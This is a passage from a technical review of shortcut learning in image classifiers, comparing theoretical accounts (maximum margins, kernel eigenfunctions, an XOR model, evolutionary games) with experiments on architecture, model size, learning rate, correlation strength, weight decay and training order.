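Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*, asked why a network would use an imperfect shortcut when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. They analysed linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy, and their explanation is based on the kind of solution this training tends to produce.

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after every training example is classified correctly. In the long run, a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. This solution can rely mainly on the shortcut if the classifier can memorise the training examples where the shortcut fails.

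Suppose the core feature is $\pm 1$ and always right, while the shortcut is $\pm 10$ and wrong for ten photographs. Each of those ten also has its own pattern of 400 speckles of size 1, by which a classifier could recognise it. Every photograph must get a score of at least 1 in favour of the correct label, and the maximum-margin solution does this with the smallest overall weights:

| | Core feature only | Maximum-margin solution |
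|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the core feature | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Contribution of the shortcut, where it is right | 0 | 0.90 |
| Contribution of the speckles, for each exception | 0 | 1.80 |
| Width of the gap | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Score of a new exception | 1.00 | −0.80 |

In the maximum-margin solution, each of the ten exceptions scores $0.10 - 0.90 + 1.80 = 1.00$, so the classifier gets every training photograph right. A new exception has different speckles, so it scores $-0.80$ and is misclassified. Without speckles to memorise, the maximum-margin solution would use the core feature alone.

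This account fits the Waterbirds result, where the network had probably memorised some of the exceptions in its training set. Puli and colleagues suggest changing the loss to discourage very large margins. Spectral decoupling is one way to do this.

### Large clusters and leading eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* argues that margins are not the whole explanation. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the error along each eigenfunction of the kernel shrinks independently. After time $t$, the fraction remaining along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If one eigenvalue is five times another, 40% of the error along the eigenfunction with the smaller eigenvalue remains when the error along the other has fallen to 1%.

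The researchers analysed a linear network on clustered data to find out which features have large eigenvalues. Most examples belong to large clusters in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and the examples where it disagrees form small clusters. The researchers proved that directions pointing towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns those directions faster.

The shortcut can also keep its advantage after training has finished. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of examples in cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\bar\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. If the centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

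$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

With centres at distance 1, the formula gives these weights for a cluster with 45% of the examples and one with 5%:

| Variance within clusters | Weight for the 45% cluster | Weight for the 5% cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 6.5 |

If the examples in each cluster are identical, the network learns the shortcut first but eventually fits the rare examples as well as the common ones. If they vary, the imbalance is permanent, because the network has to trade off errors on some clusters against errors on others, and squared error gives more weight to the clusters with more examples.

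The formula describes the linear function that best fits the training distribution. An ideal statistician limited to linear functions and squared error would choose the same weights. The formula therefore explains why a network relies on a shortcut, but not why it would rely on one more than the data justify.

The argument about margins uses the loss for spectral decoupling, which is

$$\log(1+e^{-yf}) + \frac{c}{2}f^2.$$

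A large $c$ keeps the output close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly the straight line $\log 2 - yf/2$. Adding the penalty and completing the square gives $\frac{c}{2}\left(f-\frac{y}{2c}\right)^2$ plus a constant. This is squared error with a smaller target, so the decision boundary is the same as under squared error and also favours the large clusters. When the researchers trained a two-layer ReLU network on two-dimensional data, its boundary under cross-entropy with $c=1$ matched the one under squared error.

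So a network can keep a shortcut even when its margins are tightly controlled. Margins could still matter, because the proof concerns an extremely strong penalty. A moderate one might reduce reliance on the shortcut, and the theorem doesn't measure how much of the reliance under ordinary cross-entropy comes from the margins.

The paper notes a limitation of using the eigenvalue as a guide to influence: moving a cluster's centre further out raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight. This may matter less than it seems, because the weight multiplies a larger input. The contribution at the cluster's centre is $\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2/(\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2)$, which always rises with distance.

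### A linear shortcut against an XOR signal

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses how a simple shortcut competes with a core feature that requires a nonlinear function, which a linear network can't show. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's strings of digits follows the same kind of rule. The third number is the shortcut, which disagrees with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the rest are noise.

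The network has two layers with ReLU units, and both layers learn. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. Every batch is new, so the network can't memorise exceptions. The proof follows two phases:

1. At first the output is close to zero and all examples have equal influence. Each unit has a weight on the shortcut and an output weight. If their signs differ, training quickly pushes the shortcut weight through zero until they match. The shortcut weight then grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal also multiply at a steady rate, but they get a much smaller initial boost, by a factor of about $\sqrt d$ if logarithmic factors are ignored. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100. The boost is small because the first two numbers affect whether a unit switches on only when the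 noise nearly cancels out.
2. Once the shortcut dominates, common examples have a margin of about $+\bar\gamma$ and exceptions about $-\bar\gamma$. The shortcut's growth slows as $\bar\gamma$ rises, and the growth of the XOR signal shrinks by a factor of roughly $e^{-\bar\gamma}$. This phase takes up most of the training.

The second phase is gradient starvation in a network that is still learning its features. At the end, accuracy is close to 100% on common examples and close to 0% on exceptions. By then the network has seen about as many examples as it would have needed to learn XOR without the shortcut.

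The theorem applies only if exceptions become rarer as the number of inputs $d$ grows, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$. For a fixed share of exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only simulations and a simplified calculation for one unit. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten units, the XOR signal could overtake the shortcut if exceptions were common enough. Different units then carried the two features, and the network never fully lost the shortcut.

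The simplified calculation shows how exceptions rescue the core feature. The shortcut stops growing at a margin of

$$\gamma^\star=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

At that point each common example has a gradient of size $\lambda$, and each exception has one of size $1-\lambda$. Multiplied by their shares of the data, both groups contribute $\lambda(1-\lambda)$. They pull the shortcut weight in opposite directions and cancel, but they pull the core feature's weight in the same direction. The core feature then grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^\star$. If its weight starts at 0.01, the formula gives these times until it overtakes the shortcut:

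| How often the shortcut is right | Margin where the shortcut stops growing | Time until the core feature overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 18 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 59 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 404 |

Time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Going from 90% to 95% changes it little, but going from 99% to 99.9% makes it almost seven times as long. Few results on shortcuts give numbers like these, but these numbers come from an analysis of a single unit that leaves out several terms, so we shouldn't expect an image network to match them.

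The order of learning matters for some remedies. *Just Train Twice* trains a network briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as likely exceptions to the shortcut, and trains again with more emphasis on them. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that the brief run has to last at least as long as the first phase in their analysis, because otherwise the mistakes may have little to do with the shortcut.

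### Training as an evolutionary game

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* attributes the outcome to randomness in training. It models each training example as a player with two strategies. One mainly trains a part of the network devoted to the core feature, and the other mainly trains a part devoted to the shortcut. A player's payoff is how much that example's loss falls. The strategy with the higher payoff gains players in the next round, and each player also has a small chance of switching at random.

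Each strategy gives a higher reward when more players use it. Under the theorem's conditions, the core strategy is the better choice only when more than half the players use it. If every update uses the whole training set, random switches are therefore more likely to move the population to the shortcut than away from it, and in the long run all the players adopt the shortcut. With small random batches, several core players may land in the same batch and reinforce each other, even if they are a minority overall. The researchers proved that, with such batches and enough examples, all the players eventually adopt the core strategy, provided it gives the higher reward when everyone uses it.

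The printed theorem and proof for whole-set training appear to contain two slips. The proof's last line gives the opposite outcome from the theorem, and the sign of one condition differs between the theorem and the proof. The intermediate steps support the theorem's outcome, with the sign used in the proof.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained a fully connected network on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and colour was the shortcut. Both training methods reached 100% accuracy on the training set:

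| Examples in each update | Accuracy on the i.i.d. test |
|---|---|
| All | 97.10% |
| 128 | 98.06% |

They interpret the difference as evidence that random batches reduce shortcut bias. But an i.i.d. test can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, and a difference of one point could come from better learning in general. Small batches also mean more updates per pass through the data. Plots of each example's gradient are more relevant evidence. In these plots, the examples grouped by colour after training on the whole set and by digit after training in batches. They also report that smaller batches lowered a measure of bias based on pairs of examples where colour and digit conflict.

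The theory assumes that the network contains separate parts for the two features. To check this, the researchers froze a trained network and fitted new last layers to predict digit and colour, with a penalty that favours using few units. Of the 32 units, three were used for digit and one for colour. This is weak support, because the penalty would tend to select a few units even if many others carried both features. The separate groups of units in the XOR simulations are better evidence, since they formed during ordinary training.

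The same paper connects early learning to how much of the variation in the raw images each feature explains. In a version of the data where colour matched the label 90% of the time, differences between the colour groups accounted for 25.4% of the variation in pixel values, compared with 16.6% for the digit groups. This share could measure availability without training a network, although the paper tests it on only one dataset.

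### Correlation, use and failure

The accounts so far concern whether a network learns a shortcut. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows that a shortcut's correlation with the label in training, the learning of that shortcut, and failure on new data are distinct. The model is a linear classifier with two inputs, a core feature and a shortcut, each $+1$ or $-1$. It is trained with logistic loss and a penalty on large weights. The core feature matches the label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$ and the shortcut with probability $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ can differ between training and testing.

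If the core feature is perfect, any positive correlation in training gives the shortcut some weight, but less than the core feature gets. Since both inputs have the same size, the core feature determines every prediction, and the classifier makes no errors regardless of the shortcut's value. If the core feature is imperfect, the classifier follows the shortcut whenever $\rho_{\text{train}}>\gamma$. It then makes more errors than the core feature alone would only if $\rho_{\text{test}}<\gamma$, and does worse than guessing only if $\rho_{\text{test}}<0$.

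In Li's example, a core feature predicts the label correctly 77.5% of the time, and a shortcut does so 90% of the time in training. With enough data, the classifier learns the shortcut. If the shortcut is right only 35% of the time on new data, the classifier's error rate is 65%. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the error rate is 15%, which is lower than the 22.5% from using the core feature. In a test on the second dataset, a classifier that ignores the core feature would therefore look like an improvement.

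Li's classifier follows the more reliable of two independent cues, as an ideal statistician would, so it has no shortcut bias. The model is a useful baseline because it shows how far predictivity alone can explain shortcut use when both cues are equally easy to use.

Its formulas also show that starvation can protect the core feature, because a network that learns the core feature first gets little push towards the shortcut afterwards. When the core feature perfectly predicts the label and the shortcut has no weight yet, this push is $\rho_{\text{train}}/(1+e^{w})$, where $w$ is the weight on the core feature. It falls from $0.5\rho_{\text{train}}$ at $w=0$ to $0.018\rho_{\text{train}}$ at $w=4$.

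### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts make different predictions about the three things an experimenter could most easily vary:

| Account | More reliable shortcut | Stronger shortcut | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | Not varied, as both features are perfect | Simplicity matters, not strength | Proof covers only a short run |
| Gradient starvation | Fewer exceptions to keep learning going | Network learns less of the core feature | Learning slows for all features |
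| Margins | Fewer exceptions to memorise | Wider margin from using the shortcut | Brings the network closer to the shortcut solution |
| Eigenfunctions | Faster learning and larger final weight | Faster learning | Reduces the imbalance, but not to zero if examples vary |
| XOR | Core feature overtakes later or not at all | Not varied | Helps if exceptions are common enough |
| Evolutionary game | Not varied in the theorems | Network learns the shortcut first | Effect depends on batch size |
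| Minimal model | Sudden switch at $\rho_{\text{train}}=\gamma$ | Not varied, as both features have the same size | Describes only the end of training |

The analyses agree most about strength. In all those that consider it, a stronger shortcut has an advantage, as it also does in Hermann and colleagues' kernel theorem. They agree less about training time. More passes through the same photographs won't help if a network fails on exceptions because it has memorised the ones it saw, but they might if it fails because it is still learning the core feature. Both explanations could be right under their own conditions, since the XOR simulations used new examples in every batch and the margin account depends on reusing a fixed set. Comparing training on repeated photographs with training on new ones, for the same number of updates, would distinguish the two explanations.

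In Li's model, a perfect core feature prevents all errors, but in the margin account a network may still make little use of it. The conclusions differ because the margin account includes two things that Li's model leaves out, a shortcut larger than the core feature and noise that lets the classifier memorise exceptions. Image networks have both, so the margin account probably describes them better on this point.

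The clearest conflict is about SGD. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that it leads to the shortcut, while the evolutionary model predicts that it leads to the core feature. But the XOR proof requires very large batches, which remove most of the randomness that the evolutionary model relies on. The proof also covers only a limited number of steps, whereas the evolutionary result concerns the very long run. Neither theorem rules out the other, and varying the batch size in the XOR task would be a simple test. Measurements of learning rate and weight decay in image networks are also relevant.

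### Shared filters and pooling

None of these theorems analyses a network with shared filters or pooling. The XOR account, the evolutionary account and the theorem on simplicity bias assume fully connected networks. The margin account, the cluster theorem and Li's model use linear classifiers. The general equations for the neural tangent kernel also apply to very wide convolutional networks, but they don't show which image features have the largest eigenvalues.

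This omission matters because a fully connected network treats its inputs as an unordered list. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that their analysis doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Shuffling the inputs in the same way for every example would therefore leave their result unchanged. But the same shuffling would destroy the local patterns that a convolutional network's filters detect. A theory that leaves out the layout of the image can't explain why only the convolutional network passed the stars and moons test.

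Average pooling also makes a feature's strength depend on how much of the image it covers. Suppose the last response map has 7 by 7 cells and the network averages them. A cue that produces a response of 1 in a single cell adds 1/49, or about 0.02, to the average, while a background that produces the same response in 40 cells adds about 0.82. This may partly explain why larger objects and backgrounds had an advantage in the experiments on size. But training can enlarge the response to a small cue, as it must have done for the single planted pixel, and no theorem here describes how the two effects balance.

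The theories also take the features as given. In the XOR task, the shortcut is one input and the core feature is a function of two others. A photograph has no single input for "water" or "waterbird", so a network has to build both features from edges and colours over many layers, often starting from filters it learned on ImageNet. Two features may share many of those filters, and learning one could then help the network learn the other instead of hindering it.

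So far, only experiments connect these results to image networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* presents heatmaps for individual eigenfunctions of a two-layer convolutional network. The eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues highlighted the planted patch in images of digits and the background in Waterbirds. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the labels that the network followed on Waterbirds and on celebrity photographs matched the leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did. The researchers chose those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this result shows that the kernel is consistent with the network's behaviour, but not that the kernel could have predicted the shortcut in advance.

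## Architecture and training settings: where experiments agree and conflict

The theories of simple networks leave out most of the choices involved in training an image network, including its architecture, its size and the learning rate. Researchers have tested these choices experimentally, and some of their results seem to conflict. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether the researchers started from a pretrained network and whether the training images included any exceptions to the shortcut.

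### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles and turns each tile into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every tile's numbers using those of all the other tiles, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring values. Most vision transformers also add a positional encoding, numbers that mark where each tile came from.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, a short student abstract, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks. They added a 4-by-4-pixel white square to every training image, in a different place for each class, then tested the networks on images with and without the squares. A longer preprint with the same title, by Suhail and Sethi (2025), lists the datasets as handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10.

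All the networks were nearly perfect with the squares and much worse without them. The drop was smallest for the convolutional networks and largest for the transformers. This fits the earlier test by Scimeca and colleagues, in which a transformer relied on colour alone but a convolutional network did not.

Suhail and colleagues suggest that positional encodings made the squares easy for transformers to use. Their results section supports this, since transformers without the encodings did almost as well as the convolutional networks. But in the abstract they single out transformers without the encodings as especially prone to shortcuts, so it's unclear what they found.

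Their measure is also hard to interpret. Every network scored nearly 100% with the squares, so the size of the drop mostly reflects accuracy without them. A network that would have scored poorly on these small datasets anyway would look more dependent on the shortcut than it was.

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, found that transformers could be the more robust type. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, where 95% of the birds appear on a matching background. Some of the networks had learned from 12.8 million ImageNet photographs and others from the usual 1.3 million. The table shows their worst-group accuracy:

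| Network | Parameters | 12.8 million photographs | 1.3 million photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 71.7% | 41.8% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 89.3% | 44.6% |
| Convolutional, R50x1 | 23.5 million | 75.1% | 63.5% |
| Convolutional, R101x1 | 42.5 million | 77.5% | 64.9% |
| Convolutional, R50x3 | 211 million | 80.5% | 60.3% |

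Every transformer did worse than every convolutional network after the smaller pretraining, but the small and base transformers beat all the convolutional networks after the larger one.

In a more direct test of reliance on the background, Ghosal and colleagues pasted 11,788 birds onto both water and land, and measured how often a correct answer stayed correct when the background changed. It did so in 93.9% of cases for the base transformer and 92.9% for the largest convolutional network. The transformer's lead was one point on this test, compared with nearly nine points in worst-group accuracy. Part of its advantage in worst-group accuracy may therefore come from recognising birds better. However, the pairs seem to include birds from the training set, which would make the networks look more alike.

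The researchers attribute the advantage to long-range attention. As they tightened a limit on how far away the tiles each tile drew on could be, worst-group accuracy fell steadily, and under the tightest limit the transformer failed completely on the smallest group. They imposed the limit only at test time, so some of the drop may have occurred because the network wasn't trained with it.

### Pretraining, exceptions or the type of cue

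The amount of pretraining is the best-supported reason for the disagreement, because the ranking reversed within a single study when pretraining changed. However, the transformers with less pretraining also had different augmentation, which may have contributed to the reversal.

Fine-tuning matters too. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, used networks pretrained on the smaller ImageNet and found little difference between transformers and convolutional networks on Waterbirds. On the worst group, their two transformers scored 65% and 66%, while two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ResNeXt, scored 63% and 70%. The 66% came from a DeiT, a design that scored 42% to 47% in the same column of Ghosal and colleagues' results. That gap of about 20 points is as large as most of the differences between architectures.

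Le and colleagues found a clearer difference between transformers and convolutional networks with photographs of skin. In their training set, nearly half the harmless spots had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. For the test, they inserted patches beside cancers. The transformers recognised only 12% and 16% of these cancers, while the convolutional networks recognised between 22% and 42%.

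With both the skin photographs and the white squares, no training image contradicted the shortcut, whereas Waterbirds has 240 exceptions. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' success to learning more from such exceptions. When they removed 90% of the smallest group from the training set, a convolutional network's performance fell nearly to chance, while a transformer's declined less. If transformers are better mainly at using exceptions, they would lose their advantage when there are none.

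This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies compared the two types with and without exceptions while holding pretraining fixed. Experiments by Park, Lee and colleagues on textured digits also provide evidence against it. A small attention-based network resisted a texture shortcut much better than a small convolutional one, even after initial training in which the texture always matched the digit.

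The type of cue explains less. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested four networks pretrained on ImageNet. They blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph as a watermark. In 127 of every 128 training images, the digit matched the class, and in the rest it was random. They made similarly strong shortcuts from the backgrounds in Waterbirds and from the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA. The table shows how many percentage points the shortcut added to each network's error on clean test images, compared with training on clean data:

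| Network | Watermark | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (convolutional) | 45.2 | 22.8 | 15.3 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 21.0 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 9.7 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| DeiT-Ti (transformer) | 14.1 | 17.9 | 14.6 |

A watermark is a small planted cue, like the white squares, but the transformer handled it better than two of the three convolutional networks did. The convolutional networks also differed more from each other than the transformer did from any of them except VGG-11. Knowing only that a network is convolutional therefore doesn't help much in predicting how badly a shortcut will affect it.

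### Model size

A network is overparameterised if it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its training data. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argued that enlarging a network in this way can raise its worst-group error. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues describe that work as showing the effect both in experiments and in theory, and list it among the papers that identify maximum-margin solutions as the cause. On this account, a large network can memorise the exceptions and keep the shortcut, while a small one would have to learn something that covers both the exceptions and the examples the shortcut fits.

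In pretrained networks, size can have the opposite effect. Among Ghosal and colleagues' three convolutional networks pretrained on the larger dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.5% as the number of parameters grew ninefold. All three fitted the training set perfectly, so even the smallest could memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. But when pretrained on the smaller dataset, the largest network did worst.

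Le and colleagues also got mixed results with a larger network. Moving from ResNet18 to ResNet50 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 46% to 63% but lowered it on the skin photographs from 37% to 22%. A larger pretrained network has usually also learned better features, so neither study isolates the effect of size.

The 2020 argument and the later results don't directly contradict each other, because extra capacity makes memorising easier, while pretraining can make the core feature easier to use. Depth increased shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' fully connected networks, which learned from artificial data and had no useful pretrained features.

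Network size also changes how much other settings matter. Barsbey and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut, changing the learning rate moved accuracy by about 4 percentage points in a fully connected network, 23 in a ResNet18 and 31 in a ResNet50. Comparing small and large networks at a single learning rate could easily be misleading.

### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. Suhail and colleagues found that higher rates made networks depend more on the white squares. They suggest that fast training favours the features that are easiest to learn, while slower training lets a network explore a wider range.

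In a much larger set of experiments, Barsbey and colleagues found instead that networks trained with higher learning rates were more accurate on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The choice of rate changed accuracy by up to about 50 percentage points. They used the stars and moons again, with position contradicting shape in 10% of the training images, as well as coloured digits, pairs of digits in which the brighter one was the shortcut, and CIFAR-10 photographs joined to a digit.

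In one study, changing the learning rate consistently worked as well as or better than changing the batch size, momentum or penalties on large weights, or using either of two specialised training methods. This result was based on accuracy, use of the core feature and how well the network could be compressed, considered together. The comparison excluded learning rates so high that training broke down.

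One proposed explanation for the effect of high learning rates involves exceptions, the training examples for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Early in training, a network follows the shortcut and misclassifies these examples. High learning rates make the weights grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in its wrong answers. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily, so the exceptions come to dominate the updates.

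As in the calculation for gradient starvation, the exceptions' share of the gradient grows with the margin. If 2.5% of the images are exceptions, as in the group's digit experiments, their share is 7% at a margin of 1 and 91% at a margin of 6, because by then the network has almost nothing left to learn from the common images. In Barsbey and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments, the networks in which the exceptions' share of the loss peaked highest during training were also the most accurate once the shortcut stopped working.

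The white squares matched the label in every training image, so a network that relied on them confidently made no training errors, and this mechanism could not start. High learning rates could therefore strengthen a perfect shortcut and weaken an imperfect one, in which case both studies could be correct.

The two groups also stopped training at different points. Barsbey and colleagues trained most networks until they classified every training image correctly. Suhail and Sethi report that dependence on the squares kept growing with longer training. If Suhail and Sethi trained every network for the same time, those with low learning rates may have depended less on the squares partly because they had learned less by the time training stopped. Training networks on both types of data to the same accuracy, at the same learning rates, would separate these explanations.

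Puli and colleagues suggested that high learning rates might help by making margins more even, and reported that losses on common images and exceptions were closer together at high rates. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite with pairs of digits, where the average loss on common images was about 1/100 of the loss on exceptions at a low rate, but less than 1/100,000 of it at a high one. The high-rate networks were nevertheless more robust.

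The group extends its claim to ordinary photographs without planted shortcuts. Higher learning rates improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and heatmaps showed less weight on backgrounds. This evidence is weaker than the results with planted cues, because it relies on heatmaps and the higher accuracy could have other causes.

### Correlation strength

Every study that varied the strength of the correlation found that a more reliable shortcut did more harm. The harm grew much faster at the highest correlations.

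Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, a preprint, drew a coloured border around each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often the colour matched the class. They trained a small convolutional network with about 288,000 parameters and tested it on photographs without borders:

| How often the border matched | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
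| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

Accuracy fell by 3.4 points from 50% to 80%, and by 48.3 points from 95% to 100%. At 100%, the network was guessing. No training image had a border that pointed to the wrong class, so this result, like the planted-pixel result, doesn't demonstrate a shortcut bias. The decline at lower percentages is more informative, but all the training images had borders, so some of the errors may have occurred because the test photographs looked unfamiliar.

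Pretraining can soften the drop in accuracy when the training data contains no exceptions. Le and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet18 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of exceptions, meaning birds shown on the other class's background. As exceptions fell from 50% of each class to 25%, 5% and none, accuracy fell from 84% to 74%, 46% and 22% for waterbirds on land, and from 98% to 95%, 78% and 34% for landbirds on water. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on both groups, so this one still made some use of the birds even when trained without exceptions.

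Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, another preprint, measured the cue's strength in bits as well as percentages. They laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph. If there are $K$ classes and the texture matches the label with probability $p$, the texture provides

$$I = p\log_2(Kp) + (1-p)\log_2\frac{K(1-p)}{K-1}$$

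bits of information about the label. They then fitted a simple classifier to the outputs of six pretrained networks, and to the raw pixels, without changing the networks themselves. The information column below follows from their formula, and the other columns are their averages:

| Texture matches the label | Information | Accuracy on conflicting images | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 bits | 56.9% | 4.9% |
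| 25% | 0.13 bits | 55.2% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 11.4% | 85.5% |

Park and colleagues summarise the trend as a loss of 0.187 in conflict accuracy for each unit of $p$. Extending that line to a perfect match gives an accuracy of about 40%, more than three times the measured 11.4%. A straight line fits the middle of the range but misses the steep drop. Switching to bits doesn't straighten the curve either, since accuracy falls almost three times as much over the last 1.6 bits as over the first 1.7.

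Tsoy and Konstantinov varied both how often the watermark matched the class and how visible it was. For ResNet-18, a faint watermark that matched in 15 of every 16 images added 3.1 points to the error. The increase was 7.2 points when the faint watermark matched in 127 of every 128 images, and also 7.2 points when it matched in 15 of 16 but was three times as strong. With both changes, the increase was 21.0 points, compared with about 11 if the two effects had simply added up. Frequency and visibility therefore reinforced each other, so the effect of one measured at a single level of the other may not hold at other levels.

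### Weight decay and normalisation

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. Truong and Truong argue that it can free a network from a shortcut. In their theory, a shortcut solution needs larger weights than a solution based on the core feature, so steady shrinking eventually moves the network from one to the other. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the wait should be proportional to

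$$\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{shortcut}}}{V_{\text{core}}},$$

where $V$ is the sum of the squared weights for each solution. Doubling the decay should then halve the wait.

The wait did not follow this rule on the photographs with borders. The argument is also inconsistent with the rest of the paper, because it requires the shortcut to have larger weights, while the paper's explanation of why networks find the shortcut first gives it smaller ones.

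The effect of decay on accuracy varied between networks and datasets. For CIFAR-10, where the border matched 95% of the time, the figures below are accuracy on photographs without borders. The figures for the other datasets are worst-group accuracy.

| Network and data | Weak decay | Medium decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet18 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
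| ResNet18 with batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Small network, CelebA | 89.1% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| Small network, Waterbirds | 7–9% | 7–9% | 7–9% |

Medium decay was best for both versions of ResNet18, as the theory predicts. For the small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy peaks at medium decay according to a figure caption, but the ranges in the text favour weak decay. On Waterbirds, decay made no clear difference, and the score was 7–9%. Sagawa and colleagues got 60% with ordinary training of a pretrained ResNet-50, so the lack of pretraining seems to have hurt much more than any choice of decay could help.

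Normalisation mattered more than weight decay in one comparison. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its average and spread over a batch of images, while group normalisation does so over groups of channels within one image. With medium decay, ResNet18 scored 78.1% with batch normalisation, 69.8% with none and 50.5% with group normalisation. The weights shrank by about two thirds from their peak in both normalised networks, so shrinking the weights alone did not remove the shortcut. Each figure comes from a single training run, but repeated runs of the small network varied by only about two points, so the 28-point gap between batch and group normalisation is hard to dismiss as chance. Other settings could change the gap.

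### The order of training

If a network learns the core feature before it is exposed to a reliable shortcut, it may be less likely to switch to the shortcut. Park and colleagues tested this with artificial images of four shapes and four textures, where shape was the correct label. When texture usually matched shape throughout training, a small convolutional network classified only 5.6% of images with conflicting cues by shape. When texture was random in the first part of training, this rose to 81.2%. Accuracy on images where the cues agreed hardly changed, at 89.4% and 87.7%.

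Making the texture unreliable in the early images helped, but making the images harder to see did not have the same benefit. Networks shown degraded images in which the texture still predicted the label remained dependent on it.

The protection was much weaker on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet18 on photographs with overlaid textures, then continued with data in which texture was a strong shortcut. The table gives averages for the two networks:

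| Early match between texture and label | Conflict accuracy before shortcut training | After 1 pass | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0% |

One pass through the new data removed most of the benefit, and by the end of training every network classified every conflicting image by its texture. This agrees with the pixel experiments by Malhotra and Bowers, in which a network that had already learned from unaltered photographs began relying on the pixel once it was added.

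Gradient starvation may explain the difference. A network that already classifies confidently by shape receives little gradient for learning the texture. Early training could bring a network close to that point on the simple shapes. On CIFAR-10, the best networks classified only 30.5% of conflicting images correctly before the shortcut was introduced, so learning the texture could still reduce the error considerably. The experiments don't test this directly, and the schedules may have differed in other ways. The CIFAR-10 result is the more relevant warning for anyone adapting a network to new data, since that data can undo careful early training almost immediately.

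### Where in a network shortcuts arise

Tsoy and Konstantinov asked which layers are responsible for the errors that a shortcut causes. They divided each of their four networks into six blocks and trained pairs of networks at the same time, one on clean images and one with some blocks trained on images containing the shortcut. They then measured two effects on the clean test images:

- **Encoding** is how much lower the error would have been if the early blocks had learned from clean images while the later ones still learned from the shortcut data.
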